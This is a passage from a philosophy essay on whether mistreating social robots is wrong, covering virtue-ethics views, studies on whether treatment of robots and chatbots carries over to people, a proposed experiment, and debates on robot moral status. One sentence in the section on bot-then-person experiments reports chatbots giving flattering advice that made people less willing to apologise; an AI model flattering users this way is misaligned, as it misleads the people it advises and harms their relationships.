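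Coeckelbergh's most persuasive example is a flight simulator, in which pilots learn real skills without flying. If virtue resembles a skill, people could practise kindness on robots and later be kind to people. Sparrow can accept that such practice could make someone kind, but he denies that it is itself kindness. The example supports a symmetry between how kind and cruel treatment of robots affect a person's character, while Sparrow's asymmetry concerns whether the treatment is virtuous or vicious in itself.

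Coeckelbergh goes further and suggests that someone who treats a robot kindly is really exercising kindness, just as a pilot in a simulator is really training. How plausible this is depends on the robot. A good simulator gives the pilot problems like those of real flight, and much of kindness is noticing what someone else needs. A robot dog that wags its tail whenever anyone touches it gives its owner very little to notice. A robot that convincingly imitated a frightened or lonely person would be better practice.

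Coeckelbergh also thinks that virtue must have something to do with consequences. He asks us to imagine an isolated person who cannot affect the world, and doubts that it makes sense to call that person virtuous. The same doubt would apply to vice, so he would probably find it hard to say that a man alone on an island becomes crueller by kicking his robot. Sparrow could answer that the man's pleasures are real even if nobody else learns of them.

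Coeckelbergh also objects that Sparrow brings back a question that virtue ethics was supposed to avoid. Philosophers turned to virtue partly so that they could criticise robot abuse without first settling what robots are like inside. But Sparrow argues that because robots have no feelings, kindness to them is not real kindness. Coeckelbergh asks who has the authority to decide whether robots have feelings, since people in power have often been wrong about the needs of those they excluded. This is a fair point about kindness, but it matters less for cruelty. The man who enjoys the robot's cries can be criticised whether or not it feels anything, though his behaviour is worse if it does.

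Coeckelbergh also wants virtue ethicists to look beyond individuals to what Alasdair MacIntyre calls practices, which are shared activities with their own history and standards of excellence, in which people learn virtues from one another. A child who kicks a robot may have learned to do so at home, at school or in a football club, and may treat animals and other children the same way. In that case the vice belongs partly to the child's surroundings, and changing them could help the child to lose it. Practices also help to explain how the three kicks differ. Engineering and acting have standards for when and how to kick something, while the man at home is not trying to meet any. A practice can also go wrong, for example if the engineer's colleagues start competing to make the robot cry the loudest.

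### Sympathy and recognition

Virtue ethics alone does not explain why kicking a robot should matter more than kicking a photocopier. Cappuccio and colleagues try to explain the difference with social recognition theory, which concerns how people come to treat one another as persons. A social robot can return a person's greeting, and the person begins to respond to it as a "pseudo-person" without deciding to, forming emotional habits in the process. Because these habits form before reflection, Cappuccio and colleagues think abusing a robot is bad even for someone who knows it is only a tool. They also reject the idea that users should simply suppress their social responses to robots, because they consider suppression neither virtuous nor effective.

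They conclude that we should treat social robots as moral patients, but they use the term more loosely than most philosophers. They deny that robots have rights or dignity, and say that our obligations concerning robots need not be owed to the robots themselves. On the properties view, robots would then be perceived moral patients, and our obligations would be indirect duties.

Cappuccio and colleagues come close to Friedman's view when they describe indulging one's bad inclinations on a robot as self-harm. They worry most about children, whose characters are still forming, and about insecure adults, who may discover a taste for domination once they have complete control over something humanlike. These are predictions, and Cappuccio and colleagues acknowledge that systematic long-term studies are still lacking.

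The paper also identifies a paradox in social robotics. Companies design robots to resemble people, but also to be owned and commanded. The more lifelike and independent the robots become, the more their owners will seem to be keeping slaves. Less human robots would be worse companions, but more human ones might lead people to neglect one another for machines or care more about robots than about people.

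### The virtuous servant owner

In *The Virtuous Servant Owner*, Navon (2021) tries to resolve this paradox by accepting the master-servant relationship and setting rules for the master. He takes the rules from the medieval Jewish philosopher Maimonides, whose legal code permitted masters to work a heathen slave relentlessly but added that virtue and wisdom required compassion. A master should share every dish with his slave, avoid humiliating him by word or hand, speak to him calmly and listen to his complaints. Navon insists that nobody can justify owning people today, and he applies the rules only to robots, leaving out those about food. Owners should say "please" and "thank you" to their robots, and not strike them or shout at them in anger.

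Navon thinks these manners protect the owner's character, and that treating the robot as a servant keeps the owner from mistaking it for a friend. On this view, anyone who believed the relationship was authentic would have to admit to being a slaveholder, and that thought should be repugnant enough to remind them that the robot is a machine. But Navon also recommends the word "servant" because "slave" is too offensive. This weakens the reminder, since plenty of people have been fond of their human servants.

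A serious objection to any such plan is that being a master may itself corrupt people. Navon quotes Frederick Douglass, who had been enslaved in the United States, on how slaveholding turned a kind and tender-hearted mistress fierce. Navon attributes the change to the social rule that she must treat a slave as less than human and force him to obey, rather than to ownership alone. An owner would never have a reason to use force on a robot that always obeys.

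Yet Navon also wants robots to object calmly when their owners abuse them, and even to refuse to comply. This would give a bad-tempered owner a reason to use force, which the robot's obedience was supposed to remove. Navon foresees that a frustrated owner might "kill" the robot, and replies that nobody can kill a mindless machine, only power it down. That is true of the robot, but his rules are meant to protect the owner's character, and smashing a robot in a rage is worse for that character than switching it off.

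Sparrow could accept Navon's rules against shouting and hitting, because breaking them might show a vice, but he would not regard saying "please" to a robot as a virtue. Navon could reply that courtesy is worth practising anyway if it stops people from getting used to giving rude orders.

### The engineer, the actor and the man who enjoys the cries

The table applies these views to the three kicks. The verdicts are reconstructions.

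| View | Engineer testing balance | Actor in a scene | Man enjoying the cries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow on character | Shows no cruelty, because she takes no pleasure in the cry | Shows no cruelty, if what he enjoys is the acting | Cruel, even though he knows the robot feels nothing |
| Sparrow on representation | Depends on what other people would take the kick to represent | Represents an assault, but as part of a story | Represents an assault and treats it as a pleasure |
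| Coeckelbergh | Acceptable if the practice of testing is a good one | Acceptable if the practice of acting is a good one | Vicious, if he deliberately makes a habit of it |
| Cappuccio and colleagues | Some risk to her character if she often has to suppress her sympathy | Less risk, because he does not have to suppress his sympathy | Both reveals and strengthens a vice |
| Navon | Allowed, if she does it calmly and for a good reason | Allowed, because the anger is only acted | Forbidden |

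Sparrow judges character mainly by motive. He would judge the engineer differently if she came to enjoy the cries and ran ten tests where two would do, even if she kicked the robot in the same way. The same would be true of an actor who kept asking for another take because he liked the sound. For Cappuccio and colleagues, a good motive offers less protection, since habits can form in people who mean no harm. Kate Darling raised a similar concern in a talk that MIT Media Lab's *What interacting with robots might reveal about human nature* quotes: "We have to figure out what happens to us if we kick the robots." Her concern applies to the engineer as much as to the man at home.

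If the man wrongly believed that the robot could feel pain, he would be trying to hurt someone, and Sparrow's comparison with attempted murder would fit him. If the engineer believed the same thing and kept testing, she might be callous without being cruel. So for Sparrow, believing that the robot can suffer makes the man's vice worse, but he can have the vice without that belief. Cappuccio and colleagues hold that abusing a robot can harm the abuser even if he knows it is a tool. Navon wants owners to remember that the robot is a machine, since he thinks they can be courteous to it without being deceived.

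According to MIT Media Lab, many viewers of the video of Boston Dynamics employees kicking Spot were horrified by what resembled cruelty to an animal, and the animal rights organisation PETA commented on it. But an onlooker usually sees only the kick, and the viewers could not tell from that what the employees felt. Kicking a robot at home is in some ways better evidence of cruelty, because the person is not running a test or following a script. They might still have lost their temper or been curious about what the robot would do, but these explanations become less likely if they kick it every evening.

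Like Kant's arguments, the virtue argument applies least to a man who has never been affected by the robot's cries and kicks it out of boredom. He takes no pleasure in pain, so Sparrow's account gives little reason to call him cruel. Ignoring the cry may not make him callous either, since he is right that it is only a recording. If he would ignore a real cry just as easily, he was already callous before he kicked the robot.

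## The evidence on whether mistreating robots changes how people treat people

Most of the case against kicking a robot depends on carry-over, meaning that how people treat robots or other AI systems changes how they treat other people. Flattery's version of Kant's argument assumes that carry-over happens. Friedman's argument requires only a change in the person's own character, but the clearest sign of that change would be worse treatment of people.

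In 2023, Flattery knew of no experiment that had people mistreat a robot and then measured how they treated other people. The newer experiments described here come closer to this design, but none fully matches it. Studies of how people perceive robot abuse, such as the video experiment by Yang and colleagues, do not measure what anyone does afterwards.

### The claim and its rivals

Suppose a man kicks his robot every day for a year and becomes ruder to his brother. The kicking may have made him ruder, but so may something else, such as losing his job. If the kicking caused the change, he would have been less rude had he left the robot alone and everything else stayed the same. Nobody can observe what would have happened in that case, so researchers compare groups of people. If they assign people to the groups at random, the groups differ at the start only by chance.

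Carry-over through practice is one of four accounts of how abusing robots relates to abusing people.

| Account | What it says about the man | What we would see in everyday life | What a randomised experiment would find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | Abusing the robot trains him to abuse people | People who abuse robots treat people worse | People assigned to abuse a robot treat people worse afterwards |
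| Relief | Abusing the robot uses up aggression he would have directed at people | Either pattern, because angrier people have more to vent | People assigned to abuse a robot treat people better afterwards |
| Separation | He keeps robots and people apart in his mind | No link, unless something else produces one | No difference |
| Shared cause | He is already cruel, so he abuses both | People who abuse robots treat people worse | No difference |

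Practice and shared cause both predict that people who abuse robots will also be unpleasant to people in everyday life, so finding this would not show which explanation is right. Lima and Morisseau (2025), in *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?*, describe Strait and colleagues' finding that people who were abusive towards robots were also abusive more often in their general tweeting. Strait and colleagues attributed this to some people being more antisocial than others, which is the shared-cause explanation. The same data would fit the practice explanation if some of those people had abused robots first.

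Different accounts can also be true of different people. If abusing robots hardened half of a group and calmed the other half equally, the average would not change, and an experiment that reported only averages would seem to support separation.

### Shared schemas, practice and relief

The most developed account of how treatment of machines might carry over to people is *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence*, by the Princeton psychologists Guingrich and Graziano (2024). It draws on the idea of a schema, a mental model that people use to make sense of something and decide how to deal with it. Guingrich and Graziano propose that a machine that seems conscious, whether or not it is, activates the schema people have for minds like their own, so how someone treats the machine affects how they later treat people.

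The schema need not involve a belief. In one study, Jaime Banks gave 469 people classic tests of whether they treat an agent as having thoughts of its own. Their answers implied that humanlike machines had minds, but this did not correlate with whether they said machines had minds when asked directly. This is a problem for Sweeney's objection, since a man might sincerely believe that his robot is a recording device while responding to it as he responds to people.

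Guingrich and Graziano illustrate practice with someone who insults a chatbot whenever he is angry. The chatbot always replies pleasantly, so he learns that insults have no bad consequences for him, and in time he starts to insult people too. Flattery describes a different process, in which a person wears down his sympathy by overriding it. A robot's response to abuse could discourage the first process while encouraging the second. If a robot cried out and then refused to cooperate, its owner would learn that abuse has consequences, but he would also have more cries to ignore.

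Some designers defend the relief account. Michal Luria, for example, has proposed "cathartic objects" for people to take their anger out on, including a cushion that vibrates when someone stabs it with a sharp tool. It shakes harder with each added tool, until they all fall out. Luria has also suggested a humanlike bust that reacts as if in pain when people throw knives at it.

Guingrich and Graziano are sceptical, because psychologists who study catharsis have mostly found that venting anger does not reduce aggression and can increase it. A 2002 paper they cite, by Brad Bushman, is about as close as older research comes to the robot case. Bushman had 600 students each write an essay, then gave them insulting feedback, supposedly from another participant. Some hit a punching bag while thinking about that person, some hit it while thinking about getting fit, and the rest sat quietly. They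 could then blast the other person with loud noise. Those who had thought about their critic while punching were the angriest and most aggressive, and sitting quietly worked better than venting.

The experiment is weak evidence about how someone who kicks a robot will treat other people. The students hit a punching bag, which doesn't cry out as a social robot might, and they did so for minutes rather than months. The target of their aggression was also the person who had insulted them. The experiment does suggest that kicking a robot is unlikely to relieve anger, at least for someone who is thinking of a real person while doing it.

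Evidence that mistreating robots doesn't relieve aggression may not be evidence that it makes people more aggressive toward others. Guingrich and Graziano write that bullying a chatbot "would only result in increased aggression toward other people", but bullying it would also bring no relief if how people treat machines had no effect on how they treat people. To support the claim that mistreating machines is practice for mistreating people, they rely mainly on studies of how people talk to machines.

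### Manners towards voice assistants and chatbots

Radhika Garg and Subhasree Sengupta followed 18 families with a voice assistant at home for an average of 58 weeks, interviewing them and analysing recordings. Guingrich and Graziano report that the children often gave the device loud, aggressive commands, and then began using the same tone with friends and family. One parent said that their son shouted when he felt ignored: "He thinks, as Google responds to such a tone, I would too."

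This is evidence that a way of speaking to a machine can carry over to people. But the boy shouted at the device because it worked, not out of cruelty, and then tried shouting elsewhere, as he might have done after shouting to a deaf grandfather. The study also had no comparison group of similar children without a voice assistant, many of whom presumably shout at their parents too.

The evidence on adults is more reassuring. For *Thank You, Siri*, Burton and Gaskin (2019) surveyed and observed 274 people to measure how polite they were in general and to digital assistants. According to BYU Marriott, the business school where Gaskin teaches, the researchers expected people's treatment of the assistants to affect how they treated one another, but found little reason to worry that it did. The Salt Lake Tribune (2019) adds that the work was preliminary and covered only college students, and that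 the researchers wondered whether children, or people with more lifelike devices, would be more affected. Being rude to a digital assistant is also very different from kicking a robot that whimpers.

Lima and Morisseau describe a study by Antonella De Angeli and Sheryl Brahnam, which found that insults and sexual comments were far more frequent and aggressive in conversations with an early chatbot called Jabberwacky than in conversations between people. De Angeli and Brahnam concluded that users knew their words were harmless. This fits separation fairly well, because these users evidently behaved differently towards the chatbot than towards people. It does not rule out a slower effect, since the study did not follow them into their later conversations.

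Lima and Morisseau think there is little evidence that people carry such behaviour into real life. They also point out that only the companies that make the assistants know how often users insult them, because the companies do not release the conversations. They add that some of the insults are jokes. They call for controlled experiments and for studies that follow the same people over time.

Guingrich and Graziano have since run a trial that does both, though with friendly conversation rather than abuse. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), they randomly assigned 183 people to chat with the companion chatbot Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in social health (a measure of how satisfied people are with their social lives) or in how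 they thought the activity had affected their relationships. After one and two weeks, the Replika users reported a somewhat stronger wish for company and support, but this difference had disappeared by the last day.

Within the Replika group, the more humanlike people found the chatbot, the more they said it had affected their dealings with family and friends (a correlation of 0.52), and they mostly thought the effect was good. Guingrich and Graziano take this as support for their account, but the support is weak because they could assign people to use the chatbot but not to find it humanlike. Someone who enjoys the conversations may rate everything about them highly. Even among people who played word games, those who saw more of a mind in the game reported a larger effect on their social lives (0.33). Finding the chatbot humanlike also made no significant difference on the separate measure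 of social health, which did not ask people to judge the chatbot's influence.

### People who watch someone else mistreat a robot

Robot abuse might also affect people who only see it. *Revealing Psychological Pathways Shaping Behavior of Customer Witnessing Robot Mistreatment* (2026), a Times Higher Education article sponsored by Hanyang University in South Korea, describes experiments that Taeshik Gong's team there published in 2025. The team used videos of customers with service robots to study how other customers respond when someone mistreats a robot.

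Researchers found two responses among people who see someone being rude to a robot. One is behavioural contagion, in which the onlooker comes to see the rudeness as normal and may copy it. The other is empathy, in which the onlooker feels concern for the robot and becomes more inclined to help. Which response prevails depends partly on how humanlike the robot is and partly on the onlooker's moral identity, meaning how important being a good person is to their view of themselves. Humanlike features such as expressive eyes can increase empathy.

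Contagion would help explain why children in Japan were more likely to attack a robot when another child did, but it concerns only how people then treat robots. Gong suggests, but does not show, that customers "may" treat human staff worse too if mistreating robots became normal. His results also show why the average effect could be small even if individual effects are large. For example, a man who shouts at a hotel robot might make one guest ruder and lead another to apologise on his behalf.

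### Experiments with a bot first and a person second

Two teams have measured how people treat a person immediately after dealing with a machine. Neither team had participants mistreat the machine, but their designs are the best available models for an experiment that tests the effects of mistreatment.

Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by being selfish, but both do better if both cooperate than if both are selfish. In two experiments with a total of 4,171 people, participants played ten rounds with a partner described to them as either a bot or a person. The partner was always a computer program that followed one of four strategies: always cooperate, always act selfishly, choose at random, or copy the participant's last move. Everyone then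 played ten rounds with a new partner, who was another participant.

People who had met a cooperative program cooperated more with the new partner at first than those who had met a random one, and those who had met a selfish program grew less cooperative as the rounds went on. The size of this effect did not depend significantly on whether people thought the program was a bot. So people can pick up selfishness from a machine and pass it on, although here the machine mistreated the people rather than the people mistreating the machine. Chatbots can apparently influence people through flattery too. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports experiments in which flattering advice made people less willing to apologise.

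Harrell and Traeger also found that people who thought they had played with a bot cooperated less with the next person, whatever the bot had done. In one experiment, their odds of cooperating were about half those of the other participants, but this could be because people who had met a bot were more likely to suspect that their next partner was one too. In the other experiment, the researchers changed how they paired people and this difference in suspicion disappeared, but the odds of cooperating were still about a quarter lower.

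Part of the remaining effect seems to come from empathy. Participants told to expect a bot reported less empathy for their partner, and those with less empathy cooperated less with the next person. But they reported this before the game began, so something about expecting a bot lowered their empathy, not anything they had done to it.

Over the rounds of the game, when their partner always cooperated, people took advantage of a bot more than of a supposed person. If exploiting a helpless partner trained people to exploit others, one might expect those who had played with the generous bot to treat the next person especially badly, but they did not. This is only slight evidence against such training, because taking points from a program in a game is hardly cruelty, and because the researchers did not assign people to exploit the bot or be kind to it.

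*People judge others more harshly after talking to bots* (Tey, Mazar and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 1,261 people. Participants spent two and a half minutes writing a funny caption for a picture with a partner they believed was either an AI or a person called Alex. The partner was always the language model GPT-4. Participants then rated a caption by "Taylor", supposedly another participant, which read "Im bearly full!"

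People who thought they had worked with an AI gave Taylor lower marks, by 0.21 to 0.24 standard deviations, which psychologists consider small. They had also been more demanding and less warm towards their partner, though not significantly less polite. Tey and colleagues think the demanding attitude spilled over into the ratings. If so, this is the best experimental evidence for something like practice. But they did not randomly assign anyone to be demanding, so believing they were working with an AI could have affected people's conversations and ratings separately. For example, people who have just asked a machine for ten captions may expect more from the next one.

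Both experiments compare a bot partner with a human one, and neither includes a group with no partner. The difference could therefore arise because dealing with a bot makes people harsher or because dealing with a person makes them kinder. Only the first would be a reason to worry about robots themselves. The researchers did not check in either experiment whether the effect lasted beyond the session.

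### When feelings in machines make people seem less human

If people treat robots badly because they see them as mere things, encouraging them to see minds in robots might help. Ouellette's conference talk on food delivery robots, *From Fiction to Friction* (2025), reported that people were more aggressive towards the robots after a dehumanising description of them, which offers some support for this idea. Gong's finding about expressive eyes also supports it somewhat. But Kim and McGill's *AI-induced dehumanization* (2024) found that seeing feelings in machines can lower people's opinion of human beings.

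Kim and McGill explain this through what they call assimilation, in which an example becomes part of people's idea of a group and changes how they see the whole group. For instance, people trust politicians in general less after thinking about one caught up in a scandal. They argue that when a machine seems to understand and express emotions, people place it closer to the category of humans. Since even an impressive machine seems to have less of a mind than a person, including it lowers the average, and people in general seem a little less human. This form of dehumanisation does not require hostility.

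Kim and McGill tested this in five experiments. In each, one group saw a machine that seemed socially and emotionally capable, and another saw one that seemed less so.

| Experiment | Participants | More / less emotionally capable machine | What the researchers measured | Result for more / less capable machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 195 | The robot Atlas dancing / doing parkour | Support for harsh working conditions (1 to 7) | 3.04 / 2.64 |
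| 2, ordinary abilities | 451 in both versions | The same two videos | Dehumanisation of people in general (1 to 7) | 3.32 / 2.99 |
| 2, superhuman vision | (as above) | The same two videos | The same | 2.83 / 3.16 |
| 3 | 651 | A therapy program / a program that analyses surveys | The same | 3.12 / 2.86 |
| 4 | 280 | An article saying AI can respond to emotions / that it does so poorly | Share choosing an Amazon gift card over a Costco one | 65% / 52% |
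| 5 | 331 | A customer service assistant that adapts to emotions / that summarises the customer's details | Share giving a bonus to support human staff | 37% / 50% |

The harsh conditions in the first experiment were replacing factory workers' meals with shakes, housing them in tiny capsule rooms, and making them wear wristbands that tracked every movement. Most people opposed all three whichever video they saw, but those who had watched Atlas dance opposed them less. The difference for the wristbands alone was not statistically significant.

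In the second experiment, participants rated how well descriptions such as "mechanical and cold, like a robot" fit people in general. Half of them also read that Atlas could see infrared, ultraviolet and X-rays. For these participants the effect reversed, and the dancing robot led them to see more humanity in people than the parkour robot did. Kim and McGill predicted this, reasoning that a robot with X-ray vision is too unlike a person to count as an example of one, so people contrast it with humans and notice what makes humans different. The reversal also counts against the idea that impressive machines simply make humans look inferior, because the more powerful robot should then have led participants to see even less humanity in people.

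Another group in the third experiment read about a program that made sophisticated medical diagnoses. They thought it was better at thinking than the survey program but no better at feeling, and they did not dehumanise people significantly more (2.92 against 2.86). So the effect seems to depend on apparent feelings, which sentient-like robots have.

The last two experiments measured choices with real consequences, but they are harder to interpret. In the fourth experiment, everyone read about harsh conditions in Amazon's warehouses before choosing a gift card, and Kim and McGill treat choosing Amazon anyway as a sign of indifference to its workers. But people who had just read a glowing account of AI might have chosen Amazon partly because they felt warmer towards a technology company. In the fifth, the description of the less emotional assistant mentioned that it could pass customers on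 to a human operator, which may have reminded people of the staff just before they could donate.

Kim and McGill also asked people to place a human being on a scale from 0, an object with no intelligence, to 100, a fully developed person. When the machine seemed emotionally capable, the average fell from about 83 to 78 in the fourth experiment and from 88 to 84 in the fifth. They estimated that the machine had only a weak effect on the final choice through this drop, with a coefficient of 0.04 in the fourth experiment, compared with 0.51 for the whole effect. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the difference in gift cards came from something other than seeing people as less human. The evidence that emotional machines slightly lower people's view of humanity is stronger than the evidence that this lower view leads them to treat workers worse.

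The participants watched or read about a machine for a few minutes and then answered questions. None of them mistreated a robot, and Kim and McGill say only that the effect is at least temporary. Their results still pose a problem for anyone who wants to protect people by encouraging them to see minds in robots. A school might persuade children that its robot has feelings so that they will stop hitting it. Being gentle to the robot could make the children gentler to one another, if Guingrich and Graziano are right about practice, but if Kim and McGill are right, the lesson could also make classmates seem slightly more like machines. Both effects could occur at once, and nobody has measured which would be larger.

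The reversal suggests that the school could avoid this problem by asking the children to be gentle while stressing how unlike a person the robot is. But stressing the difference might also weaken the empathy that Gong found in onlookers. And if behaviour carries over from robots to people only when people apply their schema for human minds to the robot, as Guingrich and Graziano think, it would reduce the benefits of kindness to robots as well as the harm of cruelty.

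### Violent video games and cruelty to animals

Without direct evidence, people often compare robot abuse with violent video games or cruelty to animals, but each comparison fits only partly. Someone playing a violent game knows, like someone hitting a robot, that the target feels nothing, but the player only presses buttons. Beating a dog is a physical attack, as hitting a robot is, but the dog suffers and the person beating it usually knows that.

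Researchers have studied violent video games far more thoroughly than the mistreatment of robots. A 2018 meta-analysis by Anna Prescott, James Sargent and Jay Hull combined 24 studies of more than 17,000 young people. Those who played violent games more were slightly more physically aggressive later, after allowing for how aggressive they had been at the start. The standardised effect was about 0.11, and about 0.08 after allowing for other differences between the players. In 2020 Aaron Drummond, James Sauer and Christopher Ferguson combined 28 studies of about 21,000 young people and found a correlation of about 0.06, and better studies tended to find smaller ones.

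These teams drew opposite conclusions from fairly similar numbers. Prescott's team thought the effect was real, while Drummond's team thought it was too small to matter and possibly a product of flaws in the studies. A correlation of 0.06 would account for less than half of one per cent of the differences in aggression between people. Since nobody randomly assigned these young people to their games, even that much may not be due to the games.

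In an experiment published in 2018, Simone Kühn and colleagues randomly assigned 77 adults to play the violent game Grand Theft Auto V daily for two months, play the peaceful game The Sims 3, or play nothing. The violent game did not make people measurably more aggressive or less empathetic. But with only about 25 people in each group, the experiment would probably have missed anything but a large effect.

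Lima and Morisseau mention games as a reason to doubt that abuse of AI assistants leads to abuse of people, since researchers have "largely reassessed" the fear that games make players violent. But they also cite evidence that sexist content in games reinforces players' prejudices. Both could be true, because games might have little effect on whether a player is willing to hit someone but more effect on which people he thinks deserve respect. If robots work the same way, the man in Sparrow's example, who beats only his black robot butler, would be more worrying than a man who kicks a robot that represents nobody in particular.

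The link between cruelty to animals and violence to people is much stronger. In 1999 Arnold Arluke and colleagues compared 153 people prosecuted for animal abuse in Massachusetts with 153 of their neighbours, matched for age and sex. The abusers were about five times as likely to have a record of violent crime, and were also more likely to have committed property and drug crimes. But the animal abuse was no more likely to come before the other offences than after them, so they did not find Hogarth's progression from animals to people.

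In a 2013 meta-analysis, Glenn Walters similarly found that animal cruelty was about as closely related to non-violent crime as to violent crime. Hurting animals seems unlikely to train people to commit non-violent crimes such as car theft, so a shared cause, such as an antisocial personality or a violent home, explains the pattern better. Practising cruelty on animals may still play some part, because court records miss most childhood cruelty, but it would be unethical to test this by assigning people to torture animals.

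The comparisons with animal cruelty and violent games therefore give little support to the idea that mistreating robots is practice for mistreating people. Cruelty to animals is a good reason to be wary of someone, and cruelty to robots may be too, but as a warning sign of how they might treat people rather than a cause of it. The evidence on games suggests that any increase in aggression from pretend violence is small on average. Robots could still have a worse effect than games, because people attack them physically or because a robot shares its owner's home, and neither comparison can rule that out.

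### What a decisive experiment would look like

Researchers could test the claim directly by lending people the same lifelike robot for two months and randomly assigning them to one of four daily routines:

- hitting the robot, which recoils and cries out
- hitting the robot with its cries and recoil switched off
- comforting the robot when it cries
- using the robot for ordinary tasks

Comparing people who hit the crying robot with people who used it for ordinary tasks would test whether mistreating a robot changes how people treat each other. Both groups need the same robot, because Kim and McGill's results suggest that simply living with an emotional machine could change how people see one another. Comparing the two groups who hit the robot would show whether its apparent suffering matters, as Flattery thinks, or whether hitting anything has the same effect. Results from the group who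 comforted it would test Coeckelbergh's idea that people can practise kindness on robots.

The researchers would then need to observe how participants treated people, preferably in situations that seemed unrelated to the study. A stranger might drop a bag in the corridor, or another participant might make an irritating mistake and need help. Observers who did not know how each participant had treated their robot would record the participants' responses at the end of the two months and again several months later. Questionnaires alone would not be enough, because people who have spent two months hitting a robot can easily guess what the researchers expect.

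The experiment would have to be large. If the true effect were 0.2 standard deviations, about the size that Tey and colleagues found, a person picked at random from the abuse group would behave worse than one picked from the comparison group only about 56% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting such an effect at the usual 5% level of significance, the number of people needed in each group is

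n = 2 × (1.960 + 0.842)² ÷ 0.2² ≈ 393

The 1.960 comes from the significance level and the 0.842 from the 80% chance. Four groups would need 1,572 people, or about 1,850 at the start if 15% dropped out, as in Guingrich and Graziano's trial. Detecting an effect half as large would take four times as many people.

Finding no significant difference would not by itself show that mistreating robots has no effect on how people treat people. The researchers would need an equivalence test to show that any effect was too small to matter. They would need about 429 people in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out effects of 0.2 standard deviations or more in either direction, assuming the true effect was zero.

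Refusals are probably a worse problem than size. Some participants would surely refuse to hit the robot, as many did in the Pleo workshop. If the gentlest people left the abuse group, the rest would treat others worse on average even if hitting the robot had changed nobody. To avoid this, the researchers would have to keep measuring the people who refused and count them in their assigned group, which would make any real effect harder to detect.

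The experiment also raises an ethical problem, because it would make some participants crueller if the practice account is right. Adults could consent to that risk, but asking children to take it would be hard to justify, and Cappuccio and colleagues worry most about children.

A safer experiment would reduce abuse that already happens. The researchers in Osaka programmed their robot to steer away from children who were likely to attack it. A school or shopping centre could switch this behaviour on in randomly chosen weeks, and observers could record how the children treated one another throughout. The robot would not need to teach the children kindness. If they pushed one another less in the weeks when they had fewer chances to push the robot, the most likely explanation would therefore be practice or imitation.

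## Whether robots are only perceived moral patients

The experiments on carry-over measure what mistreating robots does to people. Friedman and Flattery look for the harm in people because they think nobody can wrong the robot itself. If they are mistaken, kicking a robot could be wrong even if every future experiment found no effect on people.

The claim that a robot is only a perceived moral patient rests on the premises that only a sentient being can be a moral patient and that robots are not sentient.

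The second premise has a weaker and a stronger version. Friedman needs only the weaker one, which covers the social robots that people can buy now. Flattery assumes the stronger one for the sake of argument, that robots could never be sentient. Anyone who says that a robot can never be more than a perceived moral patient needs the stronger version, which is much harder to defend.

### Why sentience might be necessary

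*Robots with Moral Status?* (DeGrazia, 2022) and the chapter *Moral Status* both defend the first premise by arguing that only sentient beings have interests. A robot needs a charged battery to keep working, but if it feels nothing, running out of power is no worse for it than staying on.

DeGrazia does not think that a moral patient has to be alive. All known moral patients are alive, but perhaps only because there has never been a serious nonliving candidate. He also counts any form of caring as sentience, such as that of a robot annoyed at getting a child to school late for the second time in a week. If that robot had no sense of pain, a kick in the leg would not hurt it, but might upset it by making it late again. Watching for cries and flinches may therefore be a poor way to tell whether someone has wronged a sentient machine.

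DeGrazia says he has given reasons for the premise without proving it, and he invites doubters to read the rest of his article as an account of what would follow if it were true. Much of the debate involves consciousness. Harris (2022), in *The History of AI Rights Research*, searched 270 publications on the moral consideration of artificial entities and found the term "conscious" in 176.

### The relational alternative

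Coeckelbergh and Gunkel reject the first premise. According to Flattery, they object that philosophers disagree about which properties give a being moral status and what words such as "consciousness" mean, and that nobody can be certain which beings have those properties. In *Do zombie robots have rights?*, Coeckelbergh adds a consistency problem well known in animal ethics. If moral status required advanced reasoning, for example, newborn babies would not have it, and a standard low enough to include them would also include many animals.

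Coeckelbergh's alternative begins with how robots appear to people. In *Towards a social-relational approach*, part of his 2010 article on robot rights, he argues that moral consideration depends on how we experience a robot's features within a particular relationship and the society around it, so we don't need to know its real features for certain. Coeckelbergh (2013), in *The Moral Standing of Machines*, asks what makes it possible for people to ascribe moral status at all. Coeckelbergh (2018), in *Why Care About Robots?*, stresses the role of language. A family that says its robot "cries" when someone kicks it will probably see the robot differently from an engineer who says it "plays the alarm file".

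Nyholm and colleagues describe two related views. Chris Wareham draws on the ubuntu idea that people become persons through other persons, and concludes that robots could become persons in the same way. Janina Loh argues that treating a robot as a friend or partner is a "capability" and not a "shortcoming".

If the relational view is correct, it makes little sense to call a robot "only" a perceived patient. The word "only" implies that some hidden fact could prove the perception wrong, but there is no such fact if moral status comes from how people and robots respond to one another. One person's perception is still not enough, because the wider society also matters. Someone who treats his toaster as a daughter presumably has not made it a moral patient. Relationalists can still distinguish one person's response from a widely shared practice, but this differs from Friedman's distinction between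 perceived and actual patients.

The man who kicks his robot in private is a difficult case for the relational view. He treats the robot as a thing, and nobody else has a relationship with it. If moral status depends on relationships, his robot has less of it than one adopted by a kind family, and the worse people treat a robot, the weaker its claim to better treatment. We would never accept this about people. A slave whom a whole society treats as property is no less a moral patient. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel would surely agree, but to say that the society is wrong they need a standard that does not depend on how its members respond to slaves. The slaves' suffering is an obvious one, and it is a fact about the slaves themselves.

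The argument from uncertainty is not convincing either. An anaesthetist who cannot tell whether a paralysed patient feels the scalpel gives more anaesthetic because the pain would matter if it were there. Her uncertainty does not suggest that something other than pain is what matters. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel are right that we cannot observe consciousness directly, which makes the properties view hard to apply but does not show that it is false. The relational view is more plausible as an explanation of how people come to give robots moral consideration than as a test of when they should.

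### Ethical behaviourism

In *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, Danaher tries to make the properties view easier to apply. He defends ethical behaviourism, the theory that if a robot consistently behaves roughly like a being we agree has moral status, we should give the robot the same status. An ethical behaviourist can agree that sentience ultimately matters, but nobody can observe another being's sentience, so Danaher argues that behaviour has to be sufficient evidence. *Can We Have Moral Status for Robots on the Cheap?* groups ethical behaviourism with the relational view as forms of "minimalism". Neither view requires us to find out what a robot is like inside before we give it moral status.

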